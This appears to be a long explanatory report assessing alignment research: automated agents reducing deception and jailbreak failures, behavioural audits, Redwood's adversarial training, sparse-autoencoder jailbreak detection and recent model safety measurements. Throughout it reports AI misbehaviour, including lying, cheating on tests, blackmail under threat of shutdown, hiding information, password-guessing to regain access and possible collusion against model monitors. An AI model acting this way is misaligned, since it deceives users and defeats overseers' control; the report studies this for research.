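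On Sonnet 4, the student's opinions about Anthropic's own comparison data were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect an elicitation failure, meaning that the model had useful opinions but they failed to draw them out. They had asked it only for a single-token reply, A or B, without letting it reason first. Their explanation is plausible, and they could test it fairly easily by asking in a better way and seeing whether the opinions become clearer. Until somebody does, it's unclear whether the idea fails on a model like Sonnet 4 or the team tested it poorly.

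The public accounts of this step are misleading. According to the technical post, the method Anthropic tried on Sonnet 4 was EM Posterior, which several others had outscored. But Anthropic described it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's results had vanished in production. A reader of these accounts could easily conclude, wrongly, that the 0.97 method had failed on a commercial model.

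The step to Sonnet 4 also changed several things at once. The student was a far more capable model, the questions came from Anthropic's own data, and the training ran on its production systems. Any of these changes, alone or in combination, could have made the method fail. Wen and colleagues could have learned more from a failure if they had first tried EM Posterior on Sonnet 4 with the original chat questions, then switched to the production data.

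### Ten failures that people can already measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested transfer more thoroughly in an August 2026 follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had to train an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters in about half an hour on one processor, and the agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a more capable model.

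The follow-up's problem differs from weak-to-strong supervision because it has no weak teacher and the agents worked on failures that existing benchmarks can already detect. The follow-up therefore provides stronger evidence of transfer than the April study, but its problem leaves out more of the target problem's main difficulty.

The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

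share closed = (score − untrained score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained score)

They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root, so that a method can't score well by improving on some benchmarks and neglecting the rest. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%. By this measure, the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score it, and was 82% for deception.

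Training on several benchmarks mattered. In a separate run, the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model is reading. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, and 69%, 2% and −12% on three others. If Chen and colleagues had checked only the first of those three, they would have concluded that the method transferred very well.

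For each failure, they also held back one benchmark from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Each hidden benchmark tested the same mechanism in new circumstances. For example, a model may lie because someone pressures it or instructs it to, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. The hidden deception test kept the pressure and changed the scenarios, so passing it is little evidence that the method works on models that lie for other reasons.

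### The behavioural audit

Chen and colleagues then tested the models in conditions less like the benchmarks, using Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour, talks to the model under test, and passes the conversation to a judge. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

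For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places in the agents' rankings.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gap closed by the best method | 82% | 79% |
| Audit score of the untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Audit score with a method from the middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Audit score with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning methods did about equally well on the benchmarks, but their audit results differed. If 1 is the best possible audit score, the winning method for prompt injection closed 86% of the distance to it, and the one for deception closed 28%. The two scales may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

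Most of the benefit also came early. As agents climbed from the middle of the deception ranking to the top, their benchmark scores kept improving, but the audit detected no improvement. Someone who watched only the benchmarks would have been just as encouraged throughout. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. The benchmarks may have stopped providing useful guidance, such small models may not be able to get much safer, or the gains may have continued too slowly for the audit to detect.

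A very weak success could even be misleading about whether a method helps or hurts. One deception method near the bottom of the ranking improved slightly on the benchmarks, but its audit score was 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in the audit, and the agents were Claude models too, so they may all miss the same kinds of misbehaviour.

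### Larger models and side effects

The team next ran the same training procedure on larger models. The deception method, which the agents had developed on Gemma-2-2B, also improved the hidden benchmark score of Gemma-2-9B, a model 4.5 times as large. For all ten failures, the methods still produced gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals. The largest of these had only 14 billion parameters, and people can still check the behaviour in question.

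A more ambitious experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent was trying to improve the Petri score directly, whereas the main study used Petri as an independent test, so a similar score here is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

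The methods also had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A later version of the paper says the methods "largely" preserve general capability. Its narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops the word "reliably".

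### The comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

The people who wrote proposals could not test them. The team implemented each proposal once, and nobody fixed what went wrong. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, so they benefited from repeated testing and could learn from their mistakes. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. This may reflect the difficulty of getting a method right the first time more than the quality of the ideas.

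The size of the agents' lead also depends on which results are compared. For deception, Anthropic compares the agents' best methods, which averaged 85% over several runs, with six human ideas, which averaged 20%. It also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison direct, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

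### A stepwise check

The researcher with two models doesn't have the resources to run nine agents and a production model, but she can follow the order of these tests and improve on it. She starts by listing every difference she can think of between her experiment and the target problem, along with a test that would reduce each one.

| Difference from the target problem | Test that would reduce it |
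|---|---|
| Her questions are all of one kind | Use mathematics, coding or other new subjects |
| Her models are small and come from one family | Use larger models from other families |
| The student is only a little better than the teacher | Widen the gap between them |
| The teacher makes a small model's mistakes | Let people who know little about the subject do the teaching |
| The student learned from people who knew the answers | Use a student that never saw human answers to the task |
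| She sees scores while she develops the method | Lock the answer key away and use it once, at the end |
| Somebody can check the answers | None |

Burns and colleagues have suggested or tried versions of several of these tests. They proposed having children of about eight or nine supervise today's strongest models, to see whether human mistakes give similar results. They also used an older, weaker image model to teach one that had already learned without any human labels, and the student still did much better than the teacher. They held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks while developing their methods.

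She then makes one change at a time. If she changes three things together and the method fails, the cause could be any one of the changes, any pair, or all three, which makes seven possible explanations. If she adds the changes one by one, keeping each one if the method still works, a failure points to the latest change, either alone or combined with earlier ones. She can tell which by testing the latest change alone. When a full test would take a long time, she can look for a quicker warning sign first. Both the runner-up and EM Posterior needed a student with good opinions before training, and measuring those opinions on a new task takes far less time than training a model on it.

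She already writes down in advance which result would count as a failure, and for these tests she also writes down the result she expects and why. The best-scoring idea's PGR of 0.47 on coding shows why a prediction helps. Anthropic counted it as a successful transfer and pointed out that it was double what the human-tuned methods had achieved, but someone else could fairly say that the method had lost half its strength. The result would have been a warning if the team had predicted about 0.9, but it would have supported the team's understanding of the method if they had predicted 0.3 because the student knew less about code. Making a prediction also helps her choose tests with a high likelihood ratio, which a method would probably fail if it had only learned the quirks of her first experiment.

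Finally, she reports where the success stops. Wen and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the attempt on Sonnet 4, since it helps other researchers decide where to look next. For their study, she might report that the best method works on chat and mathematics and about half as well on coding, that another method produced no measurable gain on a production model, and that nobody yet knows which of the changes was responsible.

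### The difference that no current test can vary

Every test in her table still needs an answer key, even if she doesn't look at it until the end, and the target problem has no answer key. Anthropic says that it chose weak-to-strong supervision for its agents because that problem has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

This limits how much confidence she can gain from testing. Suppose she thinks that her method has an 80% chance of surviving each of five changes, given that it survived the ones before. It then has about a 33% chance of surviving all five:

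0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Suppose she also thinks that a method that passes all five tests has a 30% chance of still working when nobody can check the answers. Before she runs any tests, she should give the method about a 10% chance of working on the target problem (0.33 × 0.3). If it passes every test, her estimate rises to 30%. More tests of the same kind won't raise it further unless they change her mind about that 30%.

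For that step she needs an argument about why the method works and whether that reason would still hold under harder conditions. If the training works by bringing out answers the student already knows, she has to explain why a more capable student wouldn't find it easier to repeat what its overseers believe. A mistake in this argument could be hard to notice. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, warns that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's flawed judgement lets errors through. Her judgement of her own argument could be flawed too, so she should write it out separately from her test results and ask her colleague to look for mistakes.

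## Three alignment projects reassessed by their own researchers

Researchers at Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and MIRI have each published an account of a project that achieved less than they had hoped. All three groups left some record of how they judged progress during the work, so readers can compare their initial views of early successes with their later conclusions.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

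An AI system that behaves well almost all the time could still do terrible harm if it fails once at the wrong moment. Redwood's target problem, which it called high-stakes reliability, was to train systems that never fail in this way. In its easier problem, a system had to read three sentences from a story and write one more in which nobody was injured.

Redwood's project used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. People can recognise an injury when they read about one, so the project avoided the difficulty of judging work that nobody can check. Redwood left this out deliberately, hoping that other methods would deal with it and that somebody could combine the two solutions later.

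*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which one language model proposed sentences and a second, the classifier, estimated the chance that each contained an injury. The system rejected any sentence with an estimate above about 0.2%. The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction, and then tried to improve it with adversarial training. This means repeatedly looking for examples that a model gets wrong, adding them to its training data and training it again.

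They did this in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier accepted. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the last, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
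|---|---|---|
| Injurious passages missed in a random test, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Redwood Research announced its results in May 2022 as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once it sees an opportunity. The most impressive result came before any adversarial training, when filtering with a classifier set to a strict threshold cut the share of injurious sentences about 800-fold, from 2.5% to 0.003%. Redwood estimated that adversarial training then lowered the rate to 0.002%, a difference of one passage in 100,000, and warned that the error bars were large. In the updated paper, the classifiers with and without adversarial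 training missed the same number of injurious passages.

The random test could hardly have shown an improvement, because it contained only about 100,000 passages, and two misses in that many are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 per 100,000. The main evidence that adversarial training had helped was therefore the time needed to find a failure.

One reader, Oliver Habryka, noticed this at once and asked in the comments, "well, did this whole thing actually work?" He had hoped for a method that made failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, and Redwood had only doubled the time needed to find one. He acknowledged that several doublings could add up, but guessed that the first was the easiest. Ten doublings would raise the time from 13 minutes to only 222 hours, so one contractor working full time could find a failure in less than six weeks.

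Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, replied that the team had made some real progress on defence but had hoped for more. He guessed that a person without the tool would need at least several hours to find a clear failure. The team later timed contractors working without the tool, who took an average of 44 minutes to find a failure, though most of the failures were borderline. Ziegler's colleague Nate Thomas used the tool to look for a worse failure. After about 40 minutes he had a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

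In September 2022 Ziegler published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* under the username dmz. He wrote that the tone of the first report had been "too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random text or removed the worst failures. Ziegler didn't think this showed that the approach couldn't work, because poor training choices could also explain the results.

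Ziegler had several explanations for the shortfall. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate of injury as low as they could, so the contractors wrote passages that were only just injurious, and the classifier got little training on blatant injuries. The team had also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat the same tricks. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks, which would not have made it much safer in general.

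The task was also hard for the classifier, a small model that often failed because it didn't understand what was happening in the story. A larger model would have scored better, but Ziegler thought using one would have taught the team little about alignment. He wanted future tasks in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe. The team moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, which gave faster feedback than working with contractors.

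Some critics thought the outcome was predictable after years of failed attempts to defend image classifiers. Thomas agreed with a critic who thought earlier work on adversarial examples for text was the better comparison. He had tried only one model from that work, a classifier built by Meta, and said it seemed substantially less robust than Redwood's. Both views could be right, because a classifier can be more robust than earlier ones and still be far from perfectly reliable.

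### How sparse autoencoders work

Google DeepMind's project was in interpretability, where one hope is to read a model's internal activity well enough to tell whether the model is deceiving people. The activity at any point in a network is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection:

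x ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + … + fₙ × dₙ

Here x is the list of numbers, each d is a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. The collection can contain more than 100,000 features, but for any one piece of text nearly all of the f values are zero. Researchers train the SAE to keep the following quantity as low as possible:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

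The reconstruction error is the difference between x and the sum, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the training favours using few features. Researchers don't specify in advance which ideas the features should represent. They read the passages in which a feature is most active and try to work out what it stands for.

This gave them an easier problem with a convenient score. A new design counted as an improvement if it had a lower reconstruction error with the same number of active features.

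### The successes of 2023 and 2024

Two groups, one of them at Anthropic, showed in 2023 that SAEs could find features people could understand. Others then built better designs and showed that the method still worked on much larger models. DeepMind trained and publicly released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

SAEs also had practical successes, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists three from 2024. One team used SAE features to find and remove bias from a classifier, another found misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and a third stopped a model from writing a certain kind of code, with better results than other methods achieved. However, each team studied a single example, and some were more careful than others in comparing SAEs with simpler methods.

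Researchers supervised by the DeepMind team found features that seemed to be active only when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. When they turned these features up or down, the model invented facts about something unfamiliar or said it didn't know the answer to an easy question. This is good evidence that the features played some part in whether the model answered.

### The test against a simple method

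By early 2025 the DeepMind team had put a lot of effort into SAEs without knowing how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check against. The team reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. It chose to test them on detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, because other people cared about this task and the team expected SAEs to do well on it.

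Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a standard method that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in x. They trained both on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not used in training. They expected the SAEs to do better on the new requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

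They found the opposite. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 0.999 on the new requests. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fitted it well and did well on similar requests, but were distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the reason seems to be that the SAE's reconstruction of x had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent. The team also trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of on x itself, and performance fell by 0.002 on familiar requests and by 0.048 on new ones. A test on familiar requests would hardly have revealed the loss.

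SAEs did help in one way, by exposing an accidental pattern in an early version of the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, and the team noticed this when an SAE feature for question marks separated them from the other examples very well. Correcting the data probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison may understate how useful the SAEs had been.

Kantamneni and Engels had a similar experience. A few months after posting more promising results, they reported in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAEs gave no consistent advantage across 113 datasets. They described a pattern of being "initially tricked by promising results", then seeing the advantage disappear when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

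Their clearest example concerns which parts of a text a detector could use. When every method looked only at the last token (a word or part of a word), SAEs had a win rate of 2.2%. This rose to 19.6% when they let the SAE detectors use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when they let the alternative method use it too. If they had stopped after the second comparison, they would have reported a ninefold improvement, most of it due to an unfair test. They wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win, which makes it more impressive that they kept checking.

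They also checked whether newer SAE designs were better at this task. Reconstruction scores had improved steadily from one design to the next, but detection had improved marginally at best, and the difference could have been due to chance.

### What DeepMind concluded about measuring progress

Smith and colleagues found their results disheartening but didn't think these alone justified changing direction. They were more worried that other groups had found SAEs disappointing for other purposes, such as steering a model's behaviour or making it forget something, and that clear successes were rare. They gave SAE research a lower priority, speculated that the field had invested too much in it, and turned to other work, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

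In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by judging progress from reconstruction error and sparsity. It felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make a model's activity readable. Nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would allow people to do.

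The team now recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for goals researchers can't study directly. To choose a proxy task, researchers should ask whether success at it would make them believe they were closer to the goal.

How much a result should change a researcher's estimate depends on its likelihood ratio. To use invented numbers, suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that SAEs find the concepts that matter for safety. Suppose also that reconstruction error has a 95% chance of falling after a year's work if they do, and a 90% chance if they don't. A fall in error then raises her estimate only to 51%. Now suppose SAEs have a 60% chance of matching a linear probe on new jailbreaks if they find the right concepts, and a 15% chance if they don't. Matching the probe would raise her estimate to 80%, and failing to match it would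 lower her estimate to 32%.

A single failure therefore leaves a good deal of doubt, as Smith and colleagues said. Four independent failures of this kind would bring the estimate down to about 5%. But the real failures weren't fully independent, because Smith's and Kantamneni's teams both relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model and shared two authors.

Proxy tasks can also test understanding. The DeepMind team gives the example of a study in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. The researcher with two models gave her colleague a similar blind test on a smaller scale.

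DeepMind warns that people can become too good at a proxy task. A lie detector that only flags a model when it writes "I should lie now" would do very well on some tests but miss any model that lied more carefully. The team therefore advises people to keep asking how doing well on a task could stop reflecting progress toward the goal, and to replace the task if that happens. For projects that begin from curiosity, it recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task to test the findings.

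Some researchers think this would be too restrictive. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted how the most important discoveries would be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. Jack Lindsey, who leads a successful interpretability team at Anthropic, told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Since he still tests ideas eventually, the disagreement is mostly about how long to explore before testing them.

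### Defenders of the method

Several people objected that DeepMind had tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. The team had started with a human concept, harmful intent, and looked for it inside the model. One commenter pointed out that the model might use a slightly different concept, in which case an SAE could find the model's concept correctly and still do worse than a probe trained on human labels. Another, responding to Kantamneni and Engels, doubted that even a perfect SAE would have won their comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they had become less sure that a perfect SAE should win.

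Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind results, thought people's reactions should depend on what they had hoped for. Those who expected SAEs to explain a model's thinking completely and accurately had good reason to be disappointed. He had treated them as an imperfect tool that could still be useful, for example to stop a classifier from relying on gender when no available data separates gender from what the classifier should detect. But he also reported that simply deleting gendered words worked well on that task, which made the SAE result less impressive than it had seemed.

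Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Their argument fits much of the evidence. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find something nobody has thought to label, whereas researchers found the question-mark feature without looking for it. The argument also fits DeepMind's current view that SAEs remain useful for exploration.

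Other work raises doubts about what SAEs discover. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data in which they knew every true feature. They report that three of those designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although those designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Different sets of parts can add up to nearly the same total, just as 7 + 3 and 6 + 4 both make 10, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the parts the model uses. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activity, so the exact percentages might not carry over.

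According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Neel Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious aim is probably dead. Nanda, a founder of the field and a co-author of both negative studies from 2025, no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking. SAEs are still used as one method among several, but for a smaller purpose than many people had in mind in 2023.

### MIRI's new directions

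MIRI had no comparable score. In 2017 it began a research programme that involved more hands-on programming than its earlier work. It aimed to find new foundations for optimisation, identify parts of thinking that people could build transparently, and experiment with specific alignment problems. Nate Soares, its executive director, was most excited about finding a practical way to build AI that people could align without relying on the training methods behind today's models.

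MIRI (2018) described its long-standing goal as resolving enough fundamental confusions about alignment and intelligence for people to think clearly about the risks before the technology became dangerous. It called this kind of progress "deconfusion". This is sensible because people who misunderstand a problem may measure the wrong thing very accurately. It also suits the problems Soares asks about, which nobody would know how to begin solving even if the challenge were far simpler.

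However, being less confused is hard to tell apart from feeling less confused. An idea may feel clear to a researcher because she understands it, or because she has spent two years discussing it with the same colleagues. She could find out by trying to prove, predict or build something that she couldn't have before.

The *2018 Update* (2018) explained MIRI's decision not to publish new results by default. Outsiders could therefore do little to help, because they could not question whether a particular result had worked the way Habryka did for Redwood. The policy is also why no list of the programme's small wins is available to judge now. The visible success was recruitment. MIRI had wanted about ten new research staff within two years, and by the end of 2019 it had added eight and was about to add a ninth.

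In December 2019 MIRI said it felt it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. One reason was that the work was too slow, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive.

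Both statements could be true. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, the researchers complete one a year, and they think they have 15 years. They are making steady progress but will be too late. Someone who expects that pace will still feel that the work is going normally.

Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 work, and others explored new ideas. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans while still supporting the old directions on a smaller scale.

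A change in working conditions may have contributed to this decision. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved to the countryside and lived and worked in small groups. MIRI reported that research had felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles, more work on the questions that mattered most and more changes of direction. It said the biggest of these changes was the move away from the 2017 directions.

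### When each group could have known

All three groups had signs of trouble before they changed their minds.

| Project | Earlier sign | What revealed the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Injury classifier | Adversarial training had only doubled the time to find a failure, and hardly changed the failure rate on random text | The team's own measurements, a reader's question and a 40-minute attack |
| Sparse autoencoders | Nobody could say what a lower reconstruction error was worth | A comparison with a simple method on a practical task |
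| MIRI's 2017 directions | Disappointing concrete results by December 2019 | The judgement of its senior researchers |

Redwood's first report had most of the important numbers. Over the next four months, the new attack and a few further tests helped the team reinterpret them. The team had described a weak result too favourably despite having an objective measure. A stopping rule could have helped. If Redwood had written beforehand that adversarial training had to make failures at least ten times harder to find, a doubling would have been a clear failure from the start.

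DeepMind had to create a measure, but could have done so sooner. Linear probes were already common, so the team could have compared SAEs with them as soon as it had SAEs worth testing. While it tracked the reconstruction score, it had regular improvements to report and no particular reason to run the comparison.

The MIRI researchers recognised the shortfall using their own judgement, so such judgement isn't worthless. But it took them about three years, and without an outside test, nobody can check whether they were right or gave up on a good idea too early. DeepMind's decision is easier to question, because anyone who thinks the task was unfair can propose another and run it.

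These three cases can't show how common the pattern is, because they were chosen for their researchers' public admissions of disappointment. That excludes projects that succeeded, projects that researchers quietly abandoned, and teams that still mistake progress on an easier problem for progress on their target.

A disappointing project may still have been a good bet. Suppose a project uses resources worth 5 units and has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 100. On average it produces 10 units, twice what it uses, but it will disappoint its researchers nine times out of ten. Habryka, who had doubted Redwood's results from the beginning, later called the classifier a reasonable project. He also praised the team for correcting its first report, and thought the team hadn't made a similar mistake since.

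## Whether better-behaved models show progress on aligning stronger ones

Redwood, DeepMind and MIRI could judge their projects after they had ended, but the largest run of successes in alignment today is still under way. By many of their developers' own measures, the models released in 2026 deceive people and overstep their instructions less often than those of early 2025, although they are far more capable. Researchers who accept these measurements disagree about whether the field is getting closer to aligning systems more capable than their overseers or has only become good at aligning systems that people can still check.

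### What developers have measured

OpenAI reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that extra training led to about a thirtyfold drop, in controlled tests, in covert actions such as deliberately hiding relevant information from a user. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for the o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

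Anthropic uses an automated behavioural audit to compare successive models. In the audit, which is much like the one Chen and colleagues used, one AI model tempts another to misbehave. The audit had roughly 2,000 scenarios by September 2026, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026).

Scores improved quickly during 2025, but progress since then hasn't been steady. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about as well behaved as Opus 4.5, with some kinds of misbehaviour increasing. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Claude Opus 5, called the model the company's most aligned so far on this audit. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) said the same of Opus 5.5.

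OpenAI has also measured behaviour on more ordinary work. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The measures don't all improve together, however. Opus 5 did better on alignment tests than Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Yet when Anthropic's staff used Opus 5 for their own work, it tried to get round restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 had, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one case, an unfinished version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Opus 5.5 has the best audit scores, but its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of tests run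 without the safeguards Anthropic normally adds.

An audit can easily miss something rare. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, and the 2,000 scenarios are no more tempting than ordinary work. The chance that the audit catches the behaviour even once is

1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Anthropic designs the scenarios to be tempting, so the real chance should be higher, provided its staff have thought of the right temptations.

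### The case that this is progress on the target problem

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. In early 2025 he was nervous enough to write his colleagues a memo. Developers were rapidly expanding their use of reinforcement learning, and some researchers had predicted that this would produce models that secretly pursue their own goals. Early results seemed to fit that prediction, as several heavily trained models lied, cheated on programming tests, or used blackmail in test scenarios where they faced being shut down.

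By the end of the year, developers were using more reinforcement learning and their models were behaving better. In Anthropic's models, blackmail-type misbehaviour had fallen to essentially zero, and Leike wrote that his memo had aged badly. This is stronger evidence than a rising score alone, because a theory had predicted the opposite. But it counts mainly against the idea that trouble would appear early. Someone who expected serious deception only from models clever enough to get away with it has less reason to change her mind.

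Leike also offers a way to get from the easier problem to the target. He thinks researchers need only a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. That model can then work on aligning more capable systems, so researchers don't have to align a superhuman one themselves. They could check its work because alignment research is their own field. If he is right, gains on models of roughly human ability count towards the target, much as Pólya's relaxed geometry problem supplied a method for the original.

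Leike's plan depends on people being able to check that work. He reports little progress on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, although his team's oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks. He hopes to get around this by starting with areas where progress is measurable, and by having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

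One reader replied that closely related models would make the same mistakes, whereas independent research groups make different ones and correct each other. The reader added that all research involves fuzzy judgements, even in choosing what to plot, so checking them all would be impractical.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak also sees improvement, but doesn't think current models are ready to take over alignment research. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), a summary of his intuitions, he judged that models had become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He expects alignment to take many rounds of experiments, not just one clever idea, while people give models more and more important work.

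A simple formula shows how behaviour can improve while the danger grows:

expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful × average harm

| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Average harm | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Expected harm | 100 units | 500 units |

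The newer model is a quarter as likely to do harm in any one action, but does five times as much harm in total. Anthropic has described a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, in similar terms. *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card, notes that Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released "by a significant margin" and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

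Barak also thinks models have arguably passed the level at which people can supervise them reliably and at scale, yet alignment has continued to improve because developers can use models to monitor other models. If he is right, the gains already extend a little way into the target problem. But this monitoring works only as long as models don't scheme or collude to any great extent. If they began to, Barak thinks researchers would find it hard even to measure how aligned the models were.

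Roger Dearnaley guesses that the field has done about 10–20% of the work. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, he compares the effort so far with the effort that went into other hard problems.

| Problem | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| The Apollo Moon landings and the rocketry behind them | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
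| Whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check (unsolved) | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years so far |
| AI safety (unsolved) | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years so far |

If 10–20% is right, the whole job would take between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years. The lower figure is close to the effort spent on steam engines, and the higher one is less than a tenth of that spent on Apollo. Dearnaley got the estimates in the table by asking AI models, whose answers for AI safety differed several-fold. Person-years also don't measure whether the effort went in the right direction, which he judges from his own survey of what the field has learned.

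He doesn't expect the field to finish before superhuman AI arrives, and wants it to grow more than twice as fast as it does now. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also thinks effort matters a great deal. According to Transformer, he has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

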